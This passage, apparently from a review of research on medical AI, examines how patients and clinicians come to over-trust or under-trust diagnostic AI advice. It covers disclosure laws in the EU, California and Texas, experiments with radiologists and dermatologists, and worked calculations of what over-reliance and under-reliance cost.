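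Medical training offers some protection against over-trust. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes an MIT study in which non-experts deferred to a language model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch the mistakes.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help, from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care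 in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Besides over-trusting the models, people often left out important symptoms, and the models sometimes mixed good suggestions with bad ones, which participants then had to sort. The models date from 2024 and newer ones are much stronger, but a patient who doesn't mention her stiff neck can mislead a strong model too. The result also shows why the public should be told how well patients do when they use a chatbot, rather than its score on medical questions. People also need to know which symptoms should make them call an ambulance whatever the chatbot advises, and that a confident tone is not evidence of accuracy.

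### What disclosure does to trust

Telling people only that AI was involved tends to lower their trust. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical advice labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor using AI. When the label mentioned AI, whether alone or with a doctor, people rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it.

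The drop after the "doctor using AI" label contrasts with Longoni and colleagues' earlier finding that resistance disappeared when AI only supported a doctor. People may react differently to a doctor who consults an AI before deciding than to advice that the two seem to have written together. Hospitals can't assume that adding "with a doctor" to a notice will make patients accept the AI.

The advice was the same under every label, so its quality can't explain the lower ratings. A label that is the same on good and bad advice can't help a patient tell them apart. It might protect someone inclined to believe a poor chatbot, but it could equally lead someone to reject a correct warning about her heart.

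More detail doesn't always help either. Bracic and colleagues told some participants that an AI had learned from data that were disproportionately white, male and wealthy. People liked that AI no less than one described without this information. Perhaps they already assumed the data were skewed, or perhaps they didn't realize that skewed data could make the AI less accurate for a rash on darker skin. A patient could act on a plainer warning, such as "this system has had little testing on skin like yours, so a dermatologist will also look".

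None of this justifies hiding the use of AI from patients. They may have a right to know, even if knowing makes them less willing to follow good advice. But a hospital that wants disclosure to improve decisions also has to explain what the result means and what its limits are for that patient, and name someone who can answer questions.

### Objecting, and what the law guarantees

To contest a decision, patients need more information than a notice gives them. Ploug and Holm, cited by Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues, propose that patients should be able to find out how the AI used their personal data, how it might be biased, how well it performs and how large a part it played in the decision. Patients also need somewhere to take an objection, such as the human review that the Geneva panel wanted. To give an independent opinion, the reviewer should examine the patient or the recording before looking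 at the AI's answer.

#### The European Union

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can generally ask for human intervention in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, and contest it. Most medical AI advises a clinician, so this right seldom applies.

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further, because it covers decisions that people make based on an AI's output. It gives the affected person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

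The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act has large gaps for patients. It covers high-risk uses listed in the Act, including emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare, but not diagnostic systems that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices. EU or national law can also restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems, so patients will probably get little from it before December 2027.

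#### US states

California's law AB 3030 took effect on 1 January 2025. When a hospital, clinic or doctor's practice uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their clinical information, it has to say so and explain how to reach a human. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed, as well as administrative messages such as appointment reminders. It doesn't cover an AI that ranks ECGs without generating a message to the patient.

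Two Texas laws apply more widely. Since 1 September 2025, SB 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires providers to disclose AI used in a health service or treatment by the day they first provide the service or treatment. In an emergency, they can disclose it later, as soon as reasonably possible.

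A doctor's review therefore removes the duty to disclose in California but not in Texas. Both states' disclosure rules mainly ensure that patients know AI was involved, which is the first thing they need, and California's also gives them a way to reach a person. Neither rule requires anyone to explain what the AI's output means for the patient.

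## Why do professionals come to believe the AI is better, or worse, than the expert?

Clinicians usually have to guess how accurate both they and an AI are, and they can be wrong about either. Patients hesitate partly because they fear an AI will overlook what is unusual about them, whereas professionals' mistaken beliefs have more to do with what they see of the system at work and what they never see.

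### Before and after the first mistake

Two well-known findings about how people treat algorithms seem to contradict each other. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. *Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it would be the better choice.

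Professionals may believe the AI is better than the expert until they see it make a mistake, and worse afterwards. Someone who has never seen the algorithm fail can judge it only by their general idea of computers, which many people think of as consistent and good at calculation. A mistake contradicts that idea. The same mistake by a colleague is less surprising, because people know that colleagues get tired. If this explanation is right, the people who expect the most from an AI are also the most likely to stop relying on it after a mistake.

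Chance makes this worse. Suppose that an AI reads 90% of ECGs correctly and a doctor reads 85% correctly. If the doctor watches the AI read ten ECGs, there is a 65% chance that she will see at least one mistake, and she may decide that the AI is unreliable. There is a 35% chance that she will see none, and she may decide that it is almost perfect. She and the AI would each have to read nearly 700 ECGs to show reliably that the AI is slightly better, and she will have made up her mind long before then.

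### The same advice with a different label

Clinicians can often judge advice for themselves, so they may care less about where it came from. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor saw eight X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the eight suggestions were right.

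Human experts had prepared all the advice. Some participants read that it came from an AI called CHEST-AI, and the rest read that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. All participants read that their source had a track record comparable to that of experts. They rated the quality of the advice on a seven-point scale and gave a final diagnosis.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency doctors |
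|---|---|---|
| **Higher rating if the advice seemed to come from a human** | 0.53 points | 0.22 points (could be chance) |
| **Lower rating if the advice was wrong** | 1.00 point | 0.40 points |
| **Followed both wrong suggestions** | 28% | 42% |
| **Rejected both wrong suggestions** | 28% | 17% |

The radiologists rated the same advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI. But the label made no detectable difference to the final diagnoses in either group. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings didn't reflect what the doctors thought.

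The figures in the table imply that radiologists followed wrong advice about 50% of the time and the other doctors about 62%. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who followed both wrong suggestions "susceptible", but these doctors may not be a distinct type of person. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of following each wrong suggestion, a quarter would follow both and a quarter would follow neither, which is close to what happened.

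So the radiologists' low opinion of AI did not stop them from following bad advice. They rated the wrong suggestions a point lower but still accepted about half of them. Some might have made the same mistakes without advice, but we can't tell how many because nobody in the experiment read the X-rays unaided.

### Which doctors trust an AI more?

Gaube and colleagues told their participants only that the AI was about as good as an expert. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues told 223 German dermatologists that the AI was right about 80% of the time. The dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

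The dermatologists were right 63% of the time before seeing the AI's answers and 65% afterwards. Copying the AI would have made them right 79% of the time. On average they moved only about a tenth of the way towards its answer, so a doctor who had put a lesion at 40 would typically move to 44 if the AI put it at 80. The scoring makes the dermatologists look somewhat worse than they were, because any answer between 41 and 60 counted as wrong, even when a doctor had moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion.

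Telling people the AI's accuracy was therefore not enough to make them use it well. One likely reason is that the dermatologists did not know their own accuracy. A doctor who believes she is right 90% of the time has little reason to follow an AI that is right 80% of the time.

Küper and colleagues also looked for personal characteristics that might explain trust:

- Dermatologists who tended to trust technology in general trusted this AI more, and therefore relied on it more.
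- Those with more years in dermatology trusted it less and relied on it less.
- Enjoying technology, feeling in control of it and enjoying difficult thinking made no detectable difference.

Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its correct advice when they had been wrong, but also more likely to abandon their own correct answers. However, trust explained only about 6% of the differences in reliance on the AI.

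Experience had a small effect on reliance. Twenty more years in the job lowered trust, which in turn lowered reliance by roughly 0.02 on a scale where 1 means adopting the AI's answer completely. Average reliance was about 0.1. The experienced dermatologists also had little reason to be more sceptical, since those with more than five years' experience were right 64.1% of the time without the AI, compared with 63.5% for the others. Experience may well help more with real patients than with the photographs used in this task.

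### Two opinions about one X-ray

A doctor can think highly of an AI and still use its advice badly. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each abnormality, with or without an AI's predictions. They also sometimes saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used.

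The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy. Open distrust can't be the main reason, because the radiologists had studied the AI's test results and 50 examples of its output before starting, and only 16% said at the end that they thought it was inaccurate. They didn't ignore it either, because seeing its predictions narrowed the average gap between their answers and the AI's by 18%.

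Agarwal and colleagues explain the result by two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading. Their calculation uses odds instead of percentages, so a probability of 50% becomes odds of 1 to 1, and 90% becomes 9 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, separate pieces of evidence can then simply be added. The model that fitted the radiologists' answers best was roughly:

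*log-odds after seeing the AI = 0.87 × log-odds from own reading + 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence*

A radiologist who combined their own reading with the AI's evidence perfectly would give each a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight, but gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the correct weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

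The radiologists' other mistake was to behave as if everything the AI detected were new information. They were looking at the same X-ray as the AI, so their own reading already included part of what it detected. They were like someone who reads the same story in two newspapers and doesn't realise that both got it from one reporter.

#### A worked example

Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. This multiplies the odds by nine, making them 1 to 1, so she puts the probability at 50%. The AI's estimate is also 50%. Her conclusion should depend on what the AI has detected.

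| What the AI has detected | Correct answer | Answer with the weights Agarwal and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the shadow she has already seen** | 50% | 64% |
| **Separate evidence, equally strong** | 90% | 64% |

If the AI has reacted to the same shadow, its result adds no new information and she should stay at 50%. If it has detected something she can't see, the odds multiply by nine again, to 9 to 1, and she should go to 90%. With the measured weights she ends up at 64% either way, which is too high in the first case and too low in the second. If she counted overlapping evidence as new and gave it full weight, she would reach 90% when the right answer was 50%, so her tendency to give the AI too little weight limits this error.

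Her estimate can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI usually gives such a shadow as high a probability of pneumonia as she does, but this time it reports only 30%. This should make her less confident, because the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow and is lower than usual. But 30% is still well above the 10% of patients who have pneumonia, so if she treats it as separate evidence, it seems to support the diagnosis. With the measured weights, her estimate rises from 50% to about 59%.

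Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 21.5% of readings, treating the AI's prediction as independent of the radiologist's own reading would push the radiologist the wrong way. In those readings, seeing the prediction made radiologists' answers worse on average. Predictions also made answers worse when they were uncertain, but improved them when they gave high confidence that an abnormality was absent. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall average hardly changed.

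Later work supports both parts of the explanation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that informative AI advice can make decisions worse if people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people gave too little weight to AI recommendations that came without a precise probability, and gave them more weight if they thought the AI was more accurate.

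Clinicians can easily make the same mistake. *Redefining intelligence* describes a Dutch dermatologist who showed a researcher a photograph of a harmless mole and said that the algorithm's low risk figure "confirmed" this. The agreement is some evidence that the mole was harmless, but if he and the algorithm relied on the same features of the photograph, it is weaker evidence than an independent second opinion, because a feature that misled one of them could have misled both.

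### Why experience may not correct the belief

Mistaken beliefs about an AI can persist even when people work with it and see the results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave doctors unusually good conditions for correcting such beliefs and found that most of them still didn't learn.

The doctors, 105 in one experiment and 118 in another, imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 fictional patients one at a time. An AI had classified half as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity, but both groups responded to it identically. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. After all 60, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the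 drug.

| | Experiment 1: drug works | Experiment 2: drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients who recover with the drug** | 70% | 70% |
| **Patients who recover without it** | 20% | 70% |
| **"High sensitivity" patients given the drug** | 89% | 78% |
| **"Low sensitivity" patients given the drug** | 56% | 37% |
| **Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity"** | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| **Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity"** | 51.0 | 47.2 |
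| **Correct rating for both groups** | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, the doctors came to believe that the AI had found a real difference between the patients. In the second, they also came to believe that a useless drug worked. Vinas and colleagues asked about the AI itself only in the first experiment. The doctors rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, above the neutral midpoint. Those who rated it as more reliable were no more influenced by its classification than the others.

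The doctors' decisions helped hide the AI's mistake. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients, so on average about 19 of those 30 would have recovered. They gave it to only 56% of the "low sensitivity" patients, so about 14 of those 30 would have recovered. A doctor who judged the AI by remembering who got better would think it had been right, although more "high sensitivity" patients recovered because she had treated more of them.

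To discover the truth, she would have had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group. In the second experiment, she would typically have left only six or seven "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to notice that they recovered as often as the treated ones. The ratings for this group were close to 70 in both experiments, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many doctors may have rated the drug by that percentage alone, ignoring how often untreated patients recovered.

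The experiments lacked an important comparison group, doctors who saw the same classification without being told it came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without describing the classification as an AI's. The doctors may therefore have trusted the label "high sensitivity" as they would any official category. That trust can be reasonable at first, since a doctor facing an unfamiliar disease with no other information has little reason to doubt the classification, but it is harder to defend after she has seen 60 patients.

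#### When nobody learns the true diagnosis

Doctors would find it harder to learn in a real clinic than in this experiment, because Vinas and colleagues told them every outcome immediately, whereas a radiologist may never find out whether she was right. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most of the chest conditions they studied have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors order it only for some patients, depending on what the radiologist recommended. An enlarged heart, for example, can be confirmed only by imaging, chest surgery or an autopsy. Lacking a better standard, they judged the radiologists against the combined opinion of five specialists.

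Which results are missing depends partly on what the AI and the doctor concluded. If both call an X-ray normal, nobody investigates further, so a disease they both missed may not be found for months, if ever. A triage system can also look better than it is, because the patients it marks as urgent get more tests, and more tests find more disease.

Without the true diagnosis, people have to judge the AI by how often it agrees with them. In another invented example, a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about each X-ray and is right 85% of the time. An AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 22 of every 100 X-rays, and the AI will be right on 13 or 14 of those. If the doctor assumes she is always right, she will count all 22 disagreements as the AI's mistakes and conclude that it is only 78% accurate.

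An equally good colleague who assumes that the AI was right every time will instead conclude that the AI is perfect and he is only 78% accurate. Both doctors have the same evidence, and another 100 X-rays would only make each more certain. When a doctor and the AI are both wrong, the case looks like a success to everyone.

This may be part of why colleagues who use the same system can keep disagreeing about it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who routinely used an AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Their rate of disagreement with the AI fell sharply after an initial period and then levelled off, but some radiologists still disagreed with it far more than others, even after years of use. The early fall could mean they had learned when the AI was right, or had stopped checking. Only a comparison with the true diagnoses could show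 which.

### Do novices over-trust and experts under-trust?

Several findings fit the popular rule that people with less expertise defer more to AI. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, the less specialised doctors followed wrong advice more often than the radiologists did. In Rainey and colleagues' study, student radiographers lost more accuracy than qualified staff when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which medical students deferred to incorrect AI advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu, one of the researchers, explains that an expert can check an AI's reasoning against what she already knows, whereas a novice may treat the reasoning as part of the evidence.

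But novices don't necessarily have a high opinion of AI. *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine* found that 82.5% of students thought the doctor's judgement should prevail when it conflicted with that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while only 8.4% thought the algorithm's should. The students may have been thinking about who would be liable rather than who was more likely to be right. People who hold this view can still defer to an AI when they face a difficult X-ray and have no firm opinion of their own.

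Qualified doctors describe themselves similarly. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* reviews 18 studies in which 64% to 86% of doctors and trainees agreed that, if a doctor disagreed with an AI, the doctor would rely on their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. The doctors interviewed for *Nothing works without the doctor* often went back to their own assessment when they could no longer follow the system's reasoning. Both responses depend on the doctor having already made an assessment. The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment saw the suggested diagnosis together with the X-ray, and many may never have formed their own assessment.

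Experts can also over-trust. The doctors in the two experiments by Vinas and colleagues had 13 and 11 years' experience on average, and most still believed a meaningless classification. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, general practitioners highly trusted results they believed came from an AI for skin lesions. These were trained doctors working outside their speciality. Even a consultant cardiologist is closer to a novice than to a dermatologist when looking at a picture of a mole.

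A specialist may be right to overrule AI advice that a junior colleague should follow, so experts who follow an AI less often are not always under-trusting it. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study are a clearer case of under-trust, because the AI was more accurate than they were and they rarely used it to correct their mistakes. But that was true of the group as a whole, and those with five years' experience or less gained no more from the AI than their more experienced colleagues.

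Seniority seems to matter less than whether someone can check the particular output and knows how good their own judgement is. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalysed the data on Agarwal and colleagues' 227 radiologists. Among radiologists who were about equally accurate, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy improved more with the AI's help. A hospital that wants to know which staff are at risk of trusting an AI too much or too little would therefore learn more from testing them on cases with known answers, and asking how sure they are of each one, than from counting their years of service.

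## How often do these beliefs lead to wrong decisions, and which error costs more?

A mistaken belief about an AI causes most of its harm when the clinician and the AI disagree, because the clinician may then abandon a correct answer (over-reliance) or keep a wrong one (under-reliance). The harm from each error depends on how many chances clinicians have to make it and how often they do.

### Following wrong advice

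In the best-known study of over-reliance, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded roughly 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for the least experienced, 24.8% for the moderately experienced and 45.5% for the most experienced. The radiologists were choosing between several grades, so these scores are less far below chance than they would be for a yes-or-no question.

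In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between junior and senior doctors. They gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had one version with a reasonable estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each case. The table gives the percentage of cases in which residents chose the correct next step, such as a biopsy.

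| | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Junior residents, all cases** | 77.3 | 45.3 |
| **Junior residents, cancer cases** | 92.0 | 48.0 |
| **Senior residents, all cases** | 90.7 | 89.3 |
| **Senior residents, cancer cases** | 88.0 | 96.0 |

Each figure for cancer cases comes from only 25 decisions, but the juniors' drop is too large to be chance. The senior residents resisted wrong advice much better than the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did, perhaps because their task made the mistakes easier to notice. The wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points away from the reasonable ones, and the residents already had a written description of what the scan showed, whereas a radiologist reading a real mammogram has to find the abnormality first.

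Everyone in both experiments had AI advice, so the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. For example, a doctor who scores 50% alone, 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice has a gap of 60 points, but wrong advice caused only 30 of those points. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports clinicians' accuracy both with and without AI. In cases where the AI was inaccurate, they were right 63% of the time alone and 53% of the time with the AI.

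#### Doctors trained to use AI

Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, *NEJM AI*, 2026). The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wanted to. The researchers randomly assigned some doctors to get error-free suggestions and others to get suggestions with serious mistakes deliberately inserted.

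*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that doctors who got flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the mistakes affected only those participants, the effect on them was about 1.4 times the average difference between the groups. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training course may have helped a little without the trial detecting it.

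#### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to distinguish this from following the AI. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose diagnoses were deliberately difficult. In 140 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses as the conversation went on. In the other 120, it produced suggestions that the doctor never saw.

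When the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 56.9% of consultations with the suggestions visible and 40.4% with them hidden. Most of the matches with visible suggestions would therefore have happened without the AI, and the difference of about 17 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Experiments that count only how often people accept wrong advice may therefore overstate over-reliance.

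The assistant still improved the doctors' diagnoses overall. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses per patient, and these included the correct one in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. Per 100 consultations, doctors' diagnoses matched a correct AI suggestion about 13 more times with the AI than without it, and a wrong suggestion about five more times.

The comparison probably overstates the assistant's benefit, because doctors without it weren't allowed to look anything up. One of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues report that the AI helped most with the hardest cases and did slight harm with the easiest, but they defined a hard case as one the unaided doctors had got wrong. The doctors probably got some of those cases wrong by chance, and those cases would have looked easier on a second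 try with or without an AI.

Doctors in a busy clinic may follow wrong advice more often than these experiments suggest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts relied more on the AI under time pressure, although experience seemed to reduce the effect.

### When the AI is switched off

Relying on an AI may also affect decisions that doctors later make without it. The main evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that doctors in the study found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before the clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards, a relative fall of about a fifth.

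The main objection is that the study compared two periods. The patients may have been healthier in the second, or the doctors busier. A comparison with similar clinics that never adopted AI would have helped rule this out. Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may look less carefully when the AI is off because they are used to it pointing out growths, and could perhaps recover quickly with a reminder. Sánchez concludes that studies like this one don't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

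A rough calculation shows where the effect would matter if it is real. In two randomised trials that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the detection rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points while it was in use. A clinic that gained that much with the AI and lost 6 points without it would have to use the AI in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies to find more adenomas than before. The loss would hardly matter in a clinic with an AI in every room, but a clinic that shares one machine between several rooms could end up worse off.

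### Rejecting right advice

Under-reliance attracts less attention because it adds no visible new errors. A doctor who ignores the AI's correct advice makes the same mistake she would have made without it.

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to check 75 MRI scans for prostate cancer. For each scan, the radiologists recorded their own diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final answer. They disagreed with the AI on 30.1% of the scans and changed their minds in only 20.4% of those disagreements. When they overruled the AI, they were right 44.4% of the time, less often than if they had guessed at random.

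The radiologists were right on 63.2% of the scans when working alone and 66.2% when using the AI, while the AI alone was right on 69.3%. In a second round, Chen and colleagues told the radiologists how they and the AI had scored and showed them the AI's answer from the start. The radiologists followed the AI somewhat more often, but their accuracy on the scans that appeared in both rounds didn't significantly improve.

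Doctors with less training in reading scans can also rely too little on AI. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees (average age 28.5) to look for bleeding on 50 head scans. Rejecting correct advice harmed their results more than accepting wrong advice, and they tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain. This is surprising, because uncertain people have the most reason to accept help.

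Another result that people often cite as evidence of under-reliance is harder to interpret. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have ignored good advice, but they had to write their own questions to GPT-4, while the researchers wrote the ones that produced the 92%. Some doctors may therefore never have received the right answer.

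The models and the ways of using them have since improved. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors who used AI did better than doctors who used conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the doctors who used AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

### A single score for reliance

In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) combined results from more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, ECGs and endoscopy videos. As in the prostate study, the clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. Each of the three answers can be right (1) or wrong (0), which makes eight possible patterns.

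| Pattern | Clinician's first answer | AI | Final answer | Appropriate reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **000** | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Only if confidence fell |
| **001** | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| **010** | Wrong | Right | Wrong | No (under-reliance) |
| **011** | Wrong | Right | Right | Yes |
| **100** | Right | Wrong | Wrong | No (over-reliance) |
| **101** | Right | Wrong | Right | Yes |
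| **110** | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
| **111** | Right | Right | Right | Only if confidence rose |

The score is the share of all cases that count as appropriate:

*appropriate reliance = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N000 with lower confidence + N111 with higher confidence) ÷ all cases*

N011 is the number of cases with the pattern 011, and so on. The clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements. Their average score for appropriate reliance was also 28%, which Cabitza and colleagues rate as poor.

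Clinicians may have handled the AI well in some of the other 72% of cases. When the clinician and the AI are both right, the score gives credit only if the clinician also becomes more confident, which is impossible for someone already at the top of the confidence scale. Cabitza and colleagues report that the AI contradicted the clinician's first answer in 27% of cases. A clinician who chose correctly in every one of those cases, and whose confidence never changed, would score about 27%.

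The clinician and the AI can both be right in most cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which 82.2% of 5,264 AI-assisted readings confirmed a diagnosis that the pathologist had already got right, and 9.1% corrected a wrong one.

The score also seems to depend heavily on how researchers calculate it. In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed what appear to be the same experiments and reported an overall score of 51%. For the ECG experiment, they reported 52%, compared with 17% in the paper by Cabitza and colleagues. A hospital shouldn't use this score to compare two systems unless the same people calculated it for both.

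#### Which error was more common?

Comparing the two errors is more useful than looking at the overall score. Cabitza and colleagues measure over-reliance by dividing the odds of pattern 100 by the odds of pattern 101, and under-reliance by dividing the odds of 010 by the odds of 011. They take the logarithm of each ratio, so a score of 0 means the mistake and the correct response were equally common.

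The paper reports inconsistent figures. The pooled value for over-reliance is −1.83 in the text and −1.50 in the results table. For under-reliance, it is 0.56 in the text and 0.70 in the table. The average gain in accuracy from using the AI is 2 percentage points in the abstract and 3.5 in the results.

The conclusion is the same with either set of values. Clinicians resisted wrong advice roughly four to six times as often as they were misled by it, but they rejected corrections nearly twice as often as they accepted them. The exception was the spinal X-ray experiment, which had only seven participants and 12 X-rays. Clinicians in that experiment accepted more corrections than they rejected.

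### What each error costs

The rates alone don't show which error does more harm. For that, we also need to know how often the clinician and the AI disagree, and which of them is right. Final accuracy is:

*own accuracy + right answers gained by switching − right answers lost by switching*

Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question about each patient and is right 75% of the time, an AI is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Because there are only two answers, one of them must be right whenever they disagree.

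- The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21.3%, of cases.
- The doctor is right and the AI wrong in 0.75 × 0.15, or about 11.3%, of cases.

If she switches to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, she gains 28% of 21.3 points and loses 28% of 11.3 points through over-reliance. She also misses the other 72% of the 21.3 points because of under-reliance. The table compares this AI with one that is right only 60% of the time.

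| Percentage points | AI right 85% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor's own accuracy** | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| **Gained by switching to right advice** | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| **Lost by switching to wrong advice (over-reliance)** | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| **Final accuracy** | 77.8 | 70.8 |
| **Missed by rejecting right advice (under-reliance)** | 15.3 | 10.8 |

Under-reliance costs nearly five times as much as over-reliance with the better AI. The costs are much closer with the worse AI, which the doctor would be better off without.

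#### Should she follow the AI more often?

Under-reliance is still the larger cost with the worse AI, but that doesn't mean the doctor should follow it more. The cost of under-reliance is the gap between her and someone who always knows when the AI is right, and she can't know that. If she switches equally often whether the AI is right or wrong, the formula simplifies to:

*final accuracy = own accuracy + switching rate × (AI's accuracy − own accuracy)*

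If she then switched to the AI's answer in another 10% of disagreements, she would gain 1 point with the better AI and lose 1.5 points with the worse one. So whether to encourage more reliance overall depends on whether she or the AI is more accurate, even if under-reliance is the more damaging error in both cases. To recover most of the missing points, she has to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

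The result also depends on the doctor switching in 28% of disagreements. With the better AI, over-reliance is the more harmful error when the doctor switches in more than about 65% of them. A trainee who switches in 80% loses 9.0 points to over-reliance and 4.3 to under-reliance. Hospitals may therefore need to warn some staff about over-reliance and others about under-reliance, even when they all use the same system.

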